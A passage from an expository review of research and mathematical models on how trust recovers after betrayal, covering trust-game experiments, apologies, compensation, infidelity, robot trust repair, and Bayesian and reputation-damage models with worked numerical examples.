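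The insults did not lead to less cooperation. Bottom and colleagues report no overall effect of timing on cooperation, although Lount and colleagues describe this experiment as showing that a late betrayal also lowered it. Bottom and colleagues report cooperation by timing for the groups whose partner made an open-ended offer of amends. Averaged over these groups, people cooperated in 2.93 of the last five rounds after an early betrayal and 2.83 after a late one. Timing did affect which explanation for the betrayal worked better.

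The messages in the longer games may also have been angrier because participants felt deceived by the program's assurances, rather than because the relationship had lasted longer. Before defecting, the program sent seven encouraging messages in the longer games, ending with "This is smooth sailing" one round before the betrayal, but only two in the shorter games. In the second experiment by Lount and colleagues, anger was almost the same whether the betrayal came after five good rounds or ten.

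The two studies also differ in when the partner cheated. Bottom and colleagues never had the partner cheat at the very start, where Lount and colleagues found the most damage. Bottom and colleagues also cite a 1967 experiment by Komorita and Mechling, in which a betrayal after ten rounds of mutual cooperation did less harm to later cooperation than one after four. There is little evidence here that a late betrayal makes cooperation harder to restore, though it may well provoke angrier words.

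Neither study can show how much cooperation survives a betrayal among people who were wary from the start. Both gave participants a text on the benefits of cooperation before the game. Lount and colleagues also excluded 14 people from the first experiment and 20 from the second because they defected in the first round, just before the betrayal or in the same round as the betrayal. They report that the exclusions made no substantial difference to the results.

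In the trust game that Abramov and colleagues ran without such a text, the partner also cheated after some trust had formed, and transfers again mostly recovered. But at the end, students' average rating of the partner's trustworthiness was still no higher than about the middle of a five-point scale. Based on the averages for each phase, men regained 79% of the drop in their transfers and women 54%. The researchers did not test this difference directly, and Schweitzer and colleagues found no significant differences between the sexes.

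### Partners who react and losses that matter

Scripted partners that keep cooperating whatever happens probably make recovery look easier than it would be with real people. In the prisoner's dilemma, they may also make it look harder, because participants can exploit them safely.

In *(Re)building Cooperation*, Guennouni, Dupret and colleagues (2026) had 318 participants play a trust game with a program trained on the choices of human first movers. The participants were the second movers, who decide how much to give back. The program switched between low, medium and high trust depending on how much it had gained or lost in the previous round. Late in each game, it sent a small sum regardless of what had happened before.

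Before the second game, half of the participants read a short text explaining that punishing a low transfer could make the other player trust them even less, and the other half solved anagrams. When the small transfer came, the anagram group retaliated by returning a smaller share, while the group that had read the text kept returning the same share. The text group was also less likely to get stuck returning little in later rounds, though a notable minority did not respond to the text.

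One small transfer is a mild violation, and the experiment measured how much people gave back, not whether they trusted the partner. The results still suggest that recovery depends partly on the injured party. Retaliation can prolong the breakdown if the partner reacts to it, but not if the partner cooperates unconditionally. The effect of the advice did not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma that participants played afterwards.

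Schweitzer and colleagues also made recovery easier by showing participants the partner's decision even when the participants had kept the money. In *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025) likewise expected such feedback to help people learn how trustworthy a partner is. They pooled 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found that the share the partner returned was by far the strongest influence on how trust changed during a game. This fits the finding that consistent good behaviour restores most cooperation. However, they measured the change from the first round to the last, so trust that collapsed and then returned would look the same as trust that never changed.

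The losses were also small enough that people could afford to give a partner another chance. Schweitzer and colleagues paid participants for only one of the seven rounds, so someone who passed $6 and got nothing back lost about 86 cents on average. In the experiment by Bottom and colleagues, points gave a chance of winning $10, and losing one round of mutual cooperation reduced a participant's expected winnings by about 36 cents.

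Giacobbi and Lalot studied people whose partner had been unfaithful, where far more was at stake, and found only a partial recovery. On average, more than three years after the betrayal, their trust had risen about one point on the five-point scale but was still below its earlier level.

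## Which violations and amends change the outcome?

People regain trust in a partner more easily after a mistake than after dishonesty, and an apology or payment that works after a mistake may do little after a lie. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure trust only once, soon after the amends, so it doesn't show how quickly trust returns or what level it eventually reaches.

### Why dishonesty is harder to live down

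A failure of competence shows a lack of skill or knowledge. A failure of integrity breaks a principle that the other person cares about, usually through lying or cheating. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why people react so differently to the two, using a theory that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed in 1979. People assume that a skilled person will sometimes perform badly, perhaps for lack of effort, but that an unskilled person cannot perform well. One success is therefore strong evidence of skill, and one failure is only weak evidence against it. However, people expect a dishonest person to behave honestly much of the time, because it benefits them or because someone is watching, and an honest person never to cheat. In the paper's example, one home run makes a player a home run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards, while one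 theft from the company makes an employee an embezzler.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An observer starts out thinking that a partner is equally likely to be good or bad. After the partner acts, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that the partner is good, multiplying them by how many times more likely a good partner was to act that way than a bad one.

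| | Competence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good partner acts well | 70% | 99% |
| Chance that a bad partner acts well | 5% | 70% |
| Belief that the partner is good, at the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one bad act | 24% | 3.2% |
| After one good act following it | 82% | 4.5% |

One success more than makes up for the failure, but the observer needs to see ten honest acts in a row before the odds are even again.

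The result depends on how often the observer expects a dishonest partner to behave well. If the observer expected this 10% of the time instead of 70%, two honest acts would be enough. Honesty is more convincing when cheating would have been easy and profitable, which may partly explain why trust returned so readily after plain cheating in the trust game. In that game, the partner could have kept the whole $18 each time but gave back half.

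### Apology and denial

An apology admits guilt but also signals an intention to do better. Kim and colleagues reasoned that after a failure of skill, the admission would do little harm, since one failure is weak evidence of incompetence, and people would believe the promise to improve. After dishonesty, they expected the admission to do more harm than the promise did good, so a denial that left some doubt about guilt should work better.

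Two hundred students watched a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior tax accountant job. The recruiter mentioned an accusation from the applicant's previous firm that she had filed a return understating a client's income. In one version she had not known the tax rules, and in the other she had done it on purpose. The applicant either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The students then rated her and said how willing they would be to hire her and give her responsibility.

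The prediction held for some of these measures. Students generally responded better to an apology after the accusation of ignorance and to a denial after the accusation of deliberate wrongdoing. The standardised coefficient for this interaction was 0.44 for the applicant's perceived integrity, 0.20 for willingness to hire her and 0.14 for the responsibilities students would give her. If the groups were about equal in size, the interaction explains about 19%, 4% and 2% of the variation in these measures, which are the squares of the coefficients. The interaction had no significant effect on her perceived competence or on students' general willingness to take a risk on her. Matching the response to the accusation therefore changed students' view of her integrity much more than their willingness to hire her or give her responsibilities.

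In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accountancy board that found her either guilty or innocent. An apology still worked better for incompetence and a denial for dishonesty, though this interaction between response and type of violation now explained only about 10% of the variation in perceived integrity and 1% in willingness to hire. Overall, students trusted her more if her response had matched the ruling. But when the board found her guilty of deliberate wrongdoing, students rated her almost as highly on most measures if she had lied about it as if she had confessed.

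Neither an apology nor a denial repaired trust completely. A separate group of 71 students rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation. Students in the first experiment, who heard her apologise or deny it, trusted her substantially more than that group did after the accusation, but generally less than it did before. This comparison is between different people. The experiments also measured trust after only a brief response, not how quickly it recovered, since nobody saw how the applicant behaved in a new job.

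Fuoli and colleagues note that later experiments found the same pattern, though those they cite are mostly by the same group of researchers. The pattern may also apply less well to repeated games, where the injured party has seen the offence and a denial is harder to believe. Kim and colleagues report that in Bottom and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment, acknowledging a defection restored cooperation better than denying it after a short interaction, but denial could work better after a longer one.

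### Paying for the damage

Money should be more convincing than words because it costs the offender something. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015), in *Is Trust for Sale?*, tested whether it also restores trust after dishonesty. They asked 127 Americans to imagine that one person had cost another $100, through either a lack of skill or insincere behaviour. The offender then paid back nothing, $100 or $150. Participants rated their trust in the offender from 1 to 7.

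| Cause of the loss | No compensation | $100 | $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | 2.95 | 5.03 | 5.42 |
| Lack of integrity | 1.37 | 1.93 | 1.84 |

After incompetence, repaying the loss raised trust by about two points, and the extra $50 made no significant difference. After dishonesty, neither payment raised trust significantly. With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, so the observed rise of half a point may be real.

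The trust scale may also exaggerate the contrast. Three of its six questions were about whether the offender meant well towards others or would lie or deceive people for gain. Someone who has just behaved insincerely will score badly on these almost by definition, and repaying the money does little to change the answers.

A second experiment used a choice instead of ratings. In the laboratory, 137 psychology students watched another player, actually a computer program, solve puzzles to earn money first for itself and then for a partner. The incompetent player did badly both times. The dishonest player solved every puzzle when earning for itself but only a few when earning for the partner, then blamed a lack of skill. Either way, the partner ended up €3 short, and the player paid back nothing, €3 or €9. The students then chose which of the two to work with on a task that needed no mathematics.

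After incompetence, a payment of €3 multiplied the odds that students would choose the offender by about 5, and a payment of €9 multiplied them by about 14. The effects of the two payments did not differ significantly. After dishonesty, the odds hardly changed with either payment, but the estimates are very imprecise. For the €3 payment, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than a third of the original odds to more than three times those odds.

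These results are good evidence that compensation helps after an honest failure and weaker evidence that it is useless after a dishonest one. Both experiments measured trust only once, after the offence, so they cannot show whether compensation restored it fully. The participants were also onlookers who had lost nothing.

### Beliefs about the offender

Someone who thinks people can change has less reason to treat one lie as proof of a dishonest character, or to hold it against a partner who now behaves well. In *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010) tested whether this belief affects recovery. Participants first read an essay arguing either that moral character can change or that it cannot, then played several rounds of a simpler version of the $6 trust game that Schweitzer and colleagues used.

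The partner, a computer program, kept the money more than once in the early rounds, then later apologised and promised to be more trustworthy. People who had read that character can change were more likely to trust it again after the apology and good behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise* calls the difference dramatic. Everyone received both the apology and the promise, so the experiment cannot show which one the belief made more effective. The comparison is based on a final choice, so it measures the level of trust and not how quickly people reached it.

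An earlier experiment suggests that a belief in change can also make people judge a violator more harshly. In *Beyond Belief* (Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Kray, 2008), 47 pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a property by email. The sellers wanted to keep it out of commercial use, while the buyers secretly planned to build a hotel. Each seller had first read either that negotiating ability can be developed or that it is fixed. After learning about the hotel, sellers who had read that ability can be developed lowered their rating of the buyer's integrity from 4.48 to 3.04 on a seven-point scale. The other sellers' rating fell only from 3.99 to 3.79.

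The experimenters then told the sellers that the buyers had been instructed to keep the plan secret. Trust rose significantly only among sellers who had read that ability can change, but the others had lost just 0.2 points and so had almost no trust to regain.

Both experiments fit the idea that people who believe traits can change revise their opinions more readily in either direction, while people who believe traits are fixed hold on to their first impression. If that is right, people who believe character is fixed should be more likely to keep trusting a partner who began well, and less likely to start trusting one who began badly. In the 2010 game, the partner cheated early, which is when Lount and colleagues found that a betrayal does the most lasting harm. The two essays were about different traits, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

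People may also judge an offender differently depending on his group. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others*, told 148 students that they tended to overestimate the number of dots in a picture, and that their partner in a trust game had either the same tendency or the opposite one. The partner returned half of the tripled investment for four rounds, kept everything in rounds 5 and 6, and then apologised and promised to do better.

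Students invested an average of 64 out of 100 tokens in round 5, before the first betrayal, and 45 in round 6. After the apology, they invested 57 (89% of the pre-violation average) if the partner came from the other group but only 48 (75%) if the partner came from their own. Cao and colleagues suggest that people expect more of their own group and punish its members more harshly for letting them down.

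In the second experiment, with 161 students, this difference appeared only when the players were competing for a bonus. When they earned a reward together, investments rose by about 17 tokens after the apology, whichever group the partner belonged to. Every partner apologised, so neither experiment shows how much the apology itself contributed. The game also ended with the first choice after the apology, so the results measure trust before anyone had seen the partner behave better.

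### Remorse after infidelity

Infidelity is also a failure of integrity. In the survey by Giacobbi and Lalot, average trust fell from 4.57 out of 5 to 1.44 when respondents discovered the betrayal. By the time of the survey, it had risen to 2.40, recovering 31% of the loss.

Respondents also rated how often their partner had used each of five kinds of behaviour to repair the relationship. The first column of figures below gives the correlation between each behaviour and the rise in trust since the low point. The second gives each behaviour's standardised coefficient in a regression that includes all five.

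| Behaviour | Correlation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Showing remorse and taking responsibility | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Reconnecting, for example by spending time together | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Explaining why the betrayal happened | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Being open about activities and whereabouts | 0.44 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Allowing monitoring of phones and accounts | 0.39 | −0.09 (not significant) |

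Together, the five behaviours accounted for about 40% of the variation in recovery, while respondents' attachment style and general readiness to trust accounted for only 4%.

A survey at one point in time cannot establish that remorse rebuilds trust and monitoring doesn't. Regaining trust may lead people to remember their partner as more remorseful. A less serious affair, or a stronger relationship beforehand, could also lead to both more remorse and more recovery. Reconnection is especially hard to interpret because almost a third of the couples had separated. Separated couples have little chance to spend time together, so this measure may partly reflect whether a couple stayed together.

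The weak result for monitoring is just as ambiguous. People who trust their partner least have the most reason to check his phone, which could hide any benefit from checking. Monitoring and openness were also so closely correlated (0.81) that the regression can hardly separate their effects. To find out what helps, researchers would need to follow couples from the discovery onwards or assign some of them to a programme that encourages particular behaviours.

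The survey also provides little evidence about how quickly trust recovers. The median time since the betrayal was 22 months, but each person rated their present trust only once, so it is unclear whether trust had levelled off or was still rising.

### Robots that fail or refuse

Experimenters have tested many of the same amends on people's trust in machines, though these experiments were not designed to show how AI agents come to trust one another. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, count three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. How people think of the robot may explain some of this difference. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, summarises a later study by the same two researchers, who found that apologies worked better when people thought the robot could feel emotion,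 and that explanations worked better when people thought it acted intentionally.

Repeated failures are harder to repair. Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored its perceived trustworthiness after the third mistake, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023). Robert suggests that there may be a limit to how often people can fully restore their trust.

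The experiment measured the level of trust after repeated failures, not the speed of recovery, and a permanent limit would be hard to establish this way. As *When Robots Say No* points out, the robot kept failing, so people may not have had time to regain trust before the next mistake. With the invented competence numbers above, three failures in a row lower an observer's odds about as much as one act of cheating, but two successes would then raise the observer's confidence above its starting point. After several failures, an apology can't substitute for the robot starting to do its job well, which may matter most.

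In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a computer game in which they fought fires alongside a robot. The robot declined to come when called only once during the game. It told half of the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate, and in both cases it came back 30 seconds later. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game | Share of loss regained |
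|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

Trust fell almost as far when the refusal came with an explanation as when it came without one. The explanation's benefit appeared over the next four ratings, when trust rose by an average of 0.79 points per rating with an explanation and 0.49 without one. This design measures both the level and the speed of recovery, but the researchers tested only the final difference in level.

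The explanation may have helped because it gave players a reason to think the robot had not let the team down, which makes it more like a denial than an apology. *When Robots Say No* cites a similar result from Bai and Chen, whose robot departed from a person's instructions while navigating. Blaming outside causes repaired trust the most, and blaming a failure of integrity repaired it the least.

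The results of a longer questionnaire, given before and after the firefighting game, are less favourable. The average score fell by 6.35 points among players who received no explanation and by 5.79 among those who did. The difference is little more than half a point, so the explanation made almost no difference on this measure. The researchers still take the results as a sign that the explanation helped trust recover, because only the decline among players who received no explanation was statistically significant.

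## How fast does trust return if an observer simply counts the evidence?

If an observer simply counts a partner's good and bad acts, trust always returns to its earlier level, but offsetting one bad act after a long good record can take a very long time. Forgetting old events speeds recovery. Trust has a permanent upper limit if the observer is certain that trustworthy partners never cheat.

In the models below, trust is the observer's estimate of the chance that the partner will behave well next time, which Jøsang calls reliability trust. The observer sees everything the partner does, unlike someone who avoids the partner after a betrayal and so gets no more evidence.

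### Counting every event

Jøsang developed the best-known model of this kind for online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers they have never met. In Jøsang and Ismail (2002), *The Beta Reputation System*, an observer who has seen *g* good events and *b* bad ones has

trust = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

The added 1 and 2 come from the starting assumption that every rate of good behaviour, from never to always, is equally likely. Trust in a stranger therefore starts at 50% and rises to 80% after seven good events and one bad one.

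The recovery time is easiest to work out from the odds of good behaviour. After *N* good events, the odds are N + 1 to 1. If *k* bad events and then *m* more good ones follow, the odds are N + m + 1 to k + 1. The two are equal when

m = k(N + 1)

After ten good events and one bad one, trust falls from 91.7% to 84.6%, and it takes 11 more good events to bring it back. After 100 good events, one bad one lowers trust only from 99.0% to 98.1%, but it takes 101 more good events to recover. A longer good record therefore makes the drop smaller but the recovery slower. If recovery meant reaching 90% of the pre-violation level, trust would never fall below the threshold in either case.

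Trust never catches up with the counterfactual baseline, because a partner who had not cheated would also have kept gaining trust. The gap is k / (n + 2), where *n* is the total number of events so far, and it has no fixed half-life. In the first example, it starts at 7.7 percentage points and takes 13 more good events to halve, then another 26 to halve again, and another 52 after that.

A severe violation can count as several ordinary ones. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that trivial deals have little influence on a rating. If a betrayal counts as five ordinary events, the partner with ten good events needs 55 more to make up for it. Jøsang and Ismail illustrate the need for such weights with the case of three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising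 each other.

### Forgetting old events

A partner's behaviour may change, so Jøsang and Ismail also let the observer discount old evidence. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an event counts as 1 when it happens, 0.9 a round later and 0.81 the round after that. Even an endless run of good events adds up to only 10, so trust can never exceed 11/12, or 91.7%. This limit applies equally to a partner who has never cheated, so it is not a result of reputation damage.

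If a partner at this limit cheats once, the earlier good events count as 9 and the bad one as 1, so trust falls to 10/12. After *n* good rounds, the bad event counts as only 0.9^n and the total is still 10, so trust is 0.9^n / 12 below the limit. This gap halves about every 6.6 rounds, whether the partner behaved well for a hundred or a thousand rounds before cheating.

The table shows how far trust is below the level it would have reached without the violation, in percentage points.

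| Good rounds since the violation | Counts everything, 10 good events before | Counts everything, 100 good events before | Forgets, 100 good events before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.04 |

Forgetting makes the initial loss much larger for a partner with a long record, because most of that record no longer counts. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a decay factor of 0.5, which halves the weight of earlier evidence with each new interaction. After five successes, a single failure lowers trust from 75% to just under 50%, compared with a drop from 86% to 75% when all evidence counts equally.

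ElSalamouny and colleagues argue that discounting the past is clearly wrong if the partner's rate of good behaviour never changes, but may improve predictions if the partner switches between states, such as a service that is sometimes in a do-not-disturb mode. They cite a rule of thumb that sets the factor at 1 − 1/m, where *m* is roughly the number of events over which behaviour stays the same. A factor of 0.9 would therefore suit a partner whose behaviour is stable for about ten events. The rule doesn't include a method for estimating *m*.

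The trust game that Schweitzer and colleagues ran allows a rough comparison with real people. Participants saw their partner return nothing twice and then $9 every time. Someone who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk should pass the safe $6 to the partner only if the chance of getting $9 back is above two-thirds. An observer who counts everything equally would estimate the chance to be that high after six good returns, one with a forgetting factor of 0.9 after five, and one with a factor of 0.5 after three. Yet participants who received no lies and no notes passed the money 57% of the time over four rounds in which they had seen at most three good returns. Many people therefore trusted again sooner than a full count would justify. They may have discounted the early cheating heavily, but they may also have started with more trust than the observer in the model, since they passed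 the money 45% of the time in the first two rounds.

Neither version explains why a betrayal at the start did so much damage in the experiments by Lount and colleagues. Twenty good rounds after the defections, a full count gives a trust level of 87.5% for a partner who defected in rounds 1 and 2, and 91.2% for one who defected in rounds 11 and 12. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, both are at about 89%. People's cooperation differed by 23 to 25 percentage points. A small difference in trust could produce such a gap only if many people were very close to the level of trust at which they would switch between cooperating and defecting.

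Trust should arguably recover more slowly than it does in these models. In *The Relationship of Trust, Demand, and Utility*, Salehi-Abari and White simulated a "con-man" who cooperates a set number of times, defects once and then repeats the pattern. Buyers using the beta model, or any of three others, kept dealing with him. If he cheats every eleventh round, an observer who counts all the evidence eventually puts his chance of cooperating at about 91%. That is correct on average but misses the pattern, and an observer who gradually forgets old evidence trusts him most just before he cheats again. Salehi-Abari and White found that a fifth model resisted the con-man. Each defection makes later good acts count for less and later defections count for more, so every recovery is slower than the last. Other models store reputation damage separately and let it limit trust.

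### An honest type that never cheats

A third observer thinks that partners come in two fixed types: the honest type never cheats, and the opportunist cheats in 30% of rounds. If the observer initially considers them equally likely, trust in a stranger is 85%. After ten good rounds, the observer is 97% sure that the partner is honest, and trust is 99%. If the partner then cheats, the observer rules out the honest type and trust drops to 70%. It stays there, at 71% of its pre-violation level, however well the partner behaves afterward, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

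Game theorists often use a type like this. In *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan 2006), households decide each period whether to produce goods, and the government then either taxes them at a moderate rate or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government never confiscates, while an opportunistic one may. If types are fixed, a single confiscation reveals that the government is opportunistic, and households never produce again. The threat of losing trust permanently deters a government that cares enough about the future from confiscating, so in equilibrium the loss never occurs.

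The ceiling exists only if the observer is completely certain that an apparent cheat was real. If the observer sometimes mistakes a good act for cheating, even an honest partner will occasionally seem to cheat. Trust can then recover, though recovery takes longer when these mistakes are rarer. If they happen in one round in 100, the partner in the example above needs ten good rounds to make up for an apparent cheat. The partner needs 16 if they happen in one round in 1,000, and 23 if they happen in one in 10,000.

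An opportunist benefits from such mistakes only for a while. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) shows that when observers see actions imperfectly, their belief that an opportunist is honest can rise again after falling, but under fairly general conditions it goes to zero in the long run. Distrust then lasts because the observer has correctly concluded that the partner is an opportunist.

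The ceiling also disappears if types can change. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a bad meal at a restaurant that used to be good, after which a customer may think "perhaps something has changed" instead of revising their view of all the earlier meals. The same reasoning can help a partner who has reformed. In the main version of Phelan's model, there is a small chance each period that a government of the other type replaces the current one without households noticing. After a confiscation, households know that the government was opportunistic, but it may since have been replaced. Their belief that the current government is trustworthy therefore restarts at a small positive number and rises with every period without a confiscation.

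The figures below apply Phelan's equations to one invented case. Each period, a government of either type has a 1% chance of being replaced. The moderate tax is 30%, and households are willing to produce if the risk of confiscation is at most 50%. The government values the next period at 90% of the current one, after allowing for the chance of replacement.

| Good periods since the confiscation | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Share of households producing |
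|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29% |
| 1 | 3% | 51% |
| 2 | 7% | 68% |
| 3 | 14% | 81% |
| 4 | 29% | 92% |
| 5 | 58% | 100% |

Production recovers well before belief does. After three good periods, 81% of households produce, although they think it only 14% likely that the government is trustworthy. They produce because even an opportunistic government has reasons to behave well for now. In equilibrium, it is indifferent between taking the little that households currently produce and waiting to take more later, and it chooses at random. Once all households produce again, it confiscates with certainty. Households therefore know that a full recovery of trust in this model is no sign that the government has reformed.

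Phelan shows that trust returns in this way as long as a change of type is possible, however unlikely. Recovery takes longer when types change less often, because belief restarts from a lower point.

### Does bad news count for more than good news?

All these observers weigh evidence consistently, but people may give bad events extra weight. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Slovic (1998) documents the survey behind this claim in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*. People read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its management. They rated bad news as having a larger effect than good news.

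These ratings cannot show how many good events make up for a bad one. The good and bad items described different events, which may not have been equally important. People also rated each item as if it were the only event, so the ratings don't measure how trust recovers after a loss. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) later tested the asymmetry in two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, and found that people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry.

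Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, collected evidence that people generally give more weight to bad things than to good ones. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a good and a bad event are equal in size. Money offers a common scale, and people often ask about twice as much to give up an object as others will pay to get it. But this ratio applies to the prices of possessions, and they report that plain gains and losses of money do not reliably show the same effect.

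In a question closer to recovery after a violation, they asked a few hundred psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time at the risk of his own, to be forgiven for one murder. The median answer was 25. The question was hypothetical and concerned forgiveness, which is not the same as trust, and it would make little sense to apply the answer to a minor violation such as a late delivery.

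None of this supports a general ratio such as 3 to 1, and the beta model also suggests that no constant ratio exists. An unbiased observer needs one good event to make up for a bad one if the partner is a stranger, 11 if the partner has ten previous good events, and 101 if the partner has a hundred. Someone who demands 11 good acts after one bad one may therefore be unbiased. If bad events counted three times as much as good ones, the 11 would become 33.

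### When slow recovery is a mistake

Slow recovery can be correct inference when a bad act reveals more about the partner than a good one does. Kim and colleagues argued that this is usually true of honesty but not of skill. Consistent with this, Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone found in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited* that bad behaviour influenced judgements of warmth much more than good behaviour did, but that the difference was smaller or absent for competence. Rozin and Royzman describe an experiment in which the effect reversed, with people still considering someone intelligent after one intelligent act and three stupid ones. A general tendency to react more strongly to anything bad would not by itself explain why ability is an exception.

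Moore, Behrends and colleagues (2015) offer an explanation in *The Role of the Baserate Frequency of Correspondent Behavior and Trait Stereotypes*. They asked people how common various behaviours are and how they expect someone with a given trait to behave. These expectations appeared to determine how much evidence people needed to accept or reject the trait.

Inference may not explain everything. Rozin and Royzman point out that heroic acts are about as rare and revealing as murders, yet saving a life does not cancel out a murder. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed a wide range of psychological research and concluded that bad events have more effect than good ones even after accounting for how informative they are. Their conclusion covers emotions, relationships and learning as well as judgments of character, so it is weaker evidence about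 how quickly people should trust a partner again.

To show that a particular person recovers too slowly, a researcher would have to ask how often that person expects honest and dishonest partners to cheat, calculate from those expectations how trust should change, and compare the result with the trust the person reports after each round. The person's choices alone would not be enough, because someone who could lose $100 or gain $10 needs to be more than about 91% sure that a partner will cooperate before taking the risk, and may hold back for a long time without any bias.

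An observer who is certain that honest partners never cheat can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. If honest partners occasionally slip, or seem to, the observer will permanently judge some of them dishonest. Later evidence cannot correct this error, because the initial assumption left no room for doubt.

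## Does a damaged reputation put a ceiling on trust?

A damaged reputation can put a ceiling on trust, but only while the damage lasts. In a recent model built around this idea, the damage fades, so trust eventually recovers in full. One published version of the model has no ceiling, and reputation damage only slows recovery. The evidence comes from simulations and company histories in which nobody measured trust, so it is unclear whether people or organisations behave this way.

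Pant and Yu (2025) designed the model in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* for organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time, such as carmakers that share designs but sell rival cars. An observer keeps two numbers for each partner, both between 0 and 1. Trust (T) responds to how the partner has just behaved. Reputation damage (R) records past violations and fades slowly. Pant and Yu call 1 − R the trust ceiling.

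### How trust and reputation damage change

Each period, the observer compares the partner's behaviour with what they expected and turns the difference into a signal, s:

s = tanh(κ × (actual behaviour − expected behaviour))

The tanh function keeps the signal between −1 and 1. The signal is roughly proportional to small differences and levels off for large ones. With κ at its typical value of 1, behaviour one unit worse than expected gives a signal of −0.76, and behaviour three units worse gives −0.995.

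Trust then changes as follows, using typical values for the rates:

- After good behaviour (s above 0), T rises by 0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R).
- After a violation (s below 0), T falls by 0.30 × |s| × T × (1 + 0.5 × D).

D measures how much the observer depends on the partner, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A violation damages trust 1.5 times as much when D is 1 as when D is 0.

Reputation damage follows its own rule:

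- After a violation, R rises by 0.60 × |s| × (1 − R).
- In every period, R also loses 3% of its existing value.

Because the signal can't go below −1, a single violation can reduce trust by at most 30%, or 45% with complete dependency. That limit is too low for the worst betrayals. In Giacobbi and Lalot's infidelity survey, average trust fell 88% of the way to the bottom of the scale. The model can produce a drop that large only after several violations in a row.

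The levelling-off also means that a partner loses more trust by falling slightly short in several periods than by falling short by the same total in one. If a partner falls three units short in one period, trust drops from 0.9 to 0.63, but if they fall one unit short in each of three periods, it drops to 0.41. Pant and Yu found in simulations that repeated small violations did 1.5 to 2.5 times as much harm as a single equivalent one. They conclude that frequent minor breaches are especially dangerous, but this result follows largely from the choice of tanh.

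The claim that trust erodes three times as fast as it builds is based on the rates of 0.30 and 0.10. The ratio is exactly three to one only when trust is 0.5 and the partner's record is clean. When trust is 0.9, a full violation lowers it by 0.27 and a good period raises it by 0.01, a ratio of 27 to 1. When trust is 0.1, a good period raises it three times as much as a full violation lowers it.

### A brake or a ceiling?

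Multiplying growth by (1 − R) slows recovery without capping it. Unless R is 1, every good period moves trust closer to 1. Even if R stayed at 0.6, which would put the supposed ceiling at 0.4, trust would climb from 0.63 to 0.9 in 33 good periods.

The project's online documentation, *Trust Dynamics*, gives a different rule for good behaviour:

T changes by 0.10 × s × (1 − R − T)

Trust has a ceiling, because it stops growing when it reaches 1 − R. If trust is already above that level, it falls even while the partner behaves well.

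The difference matters a great deal in practice. Suppose trust starts at 0.9, the partner has a clean record and the observer doesn't depend on them. The partner commits one violation, with a signal of −1, and then behaves perfectly, with a signal of 1 in every period. In both versions, the violation reduces trust to 0.63 and raises reputation damage to 0.60.

| Good periods since the violation | Ceiling (1 − R) | Trust, 2025 paper | Trust, documentation | Trust without a violation |
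|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 23 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 71 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With the paper's equation, trust stays above the "ceiling" throughout and regains its earlier level after 23 good periods. With the documentation's equation, trust first falls to 0.54 despite full cooperation. It takes 25 good periods to return to its level just after the violation and 71 to regain 0.9.

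After 35 good periods, trust is 1.07 times its pre-violation level with the paper's equation and 0.80 times with the documentation's. Relative to the level trust would have reached without the violation, the ratios are 0.96 and 0.72. A researcher who models the same violation with the same typical values can therefore find either a full recovery or a large shortfall, depending on which equation they copy.

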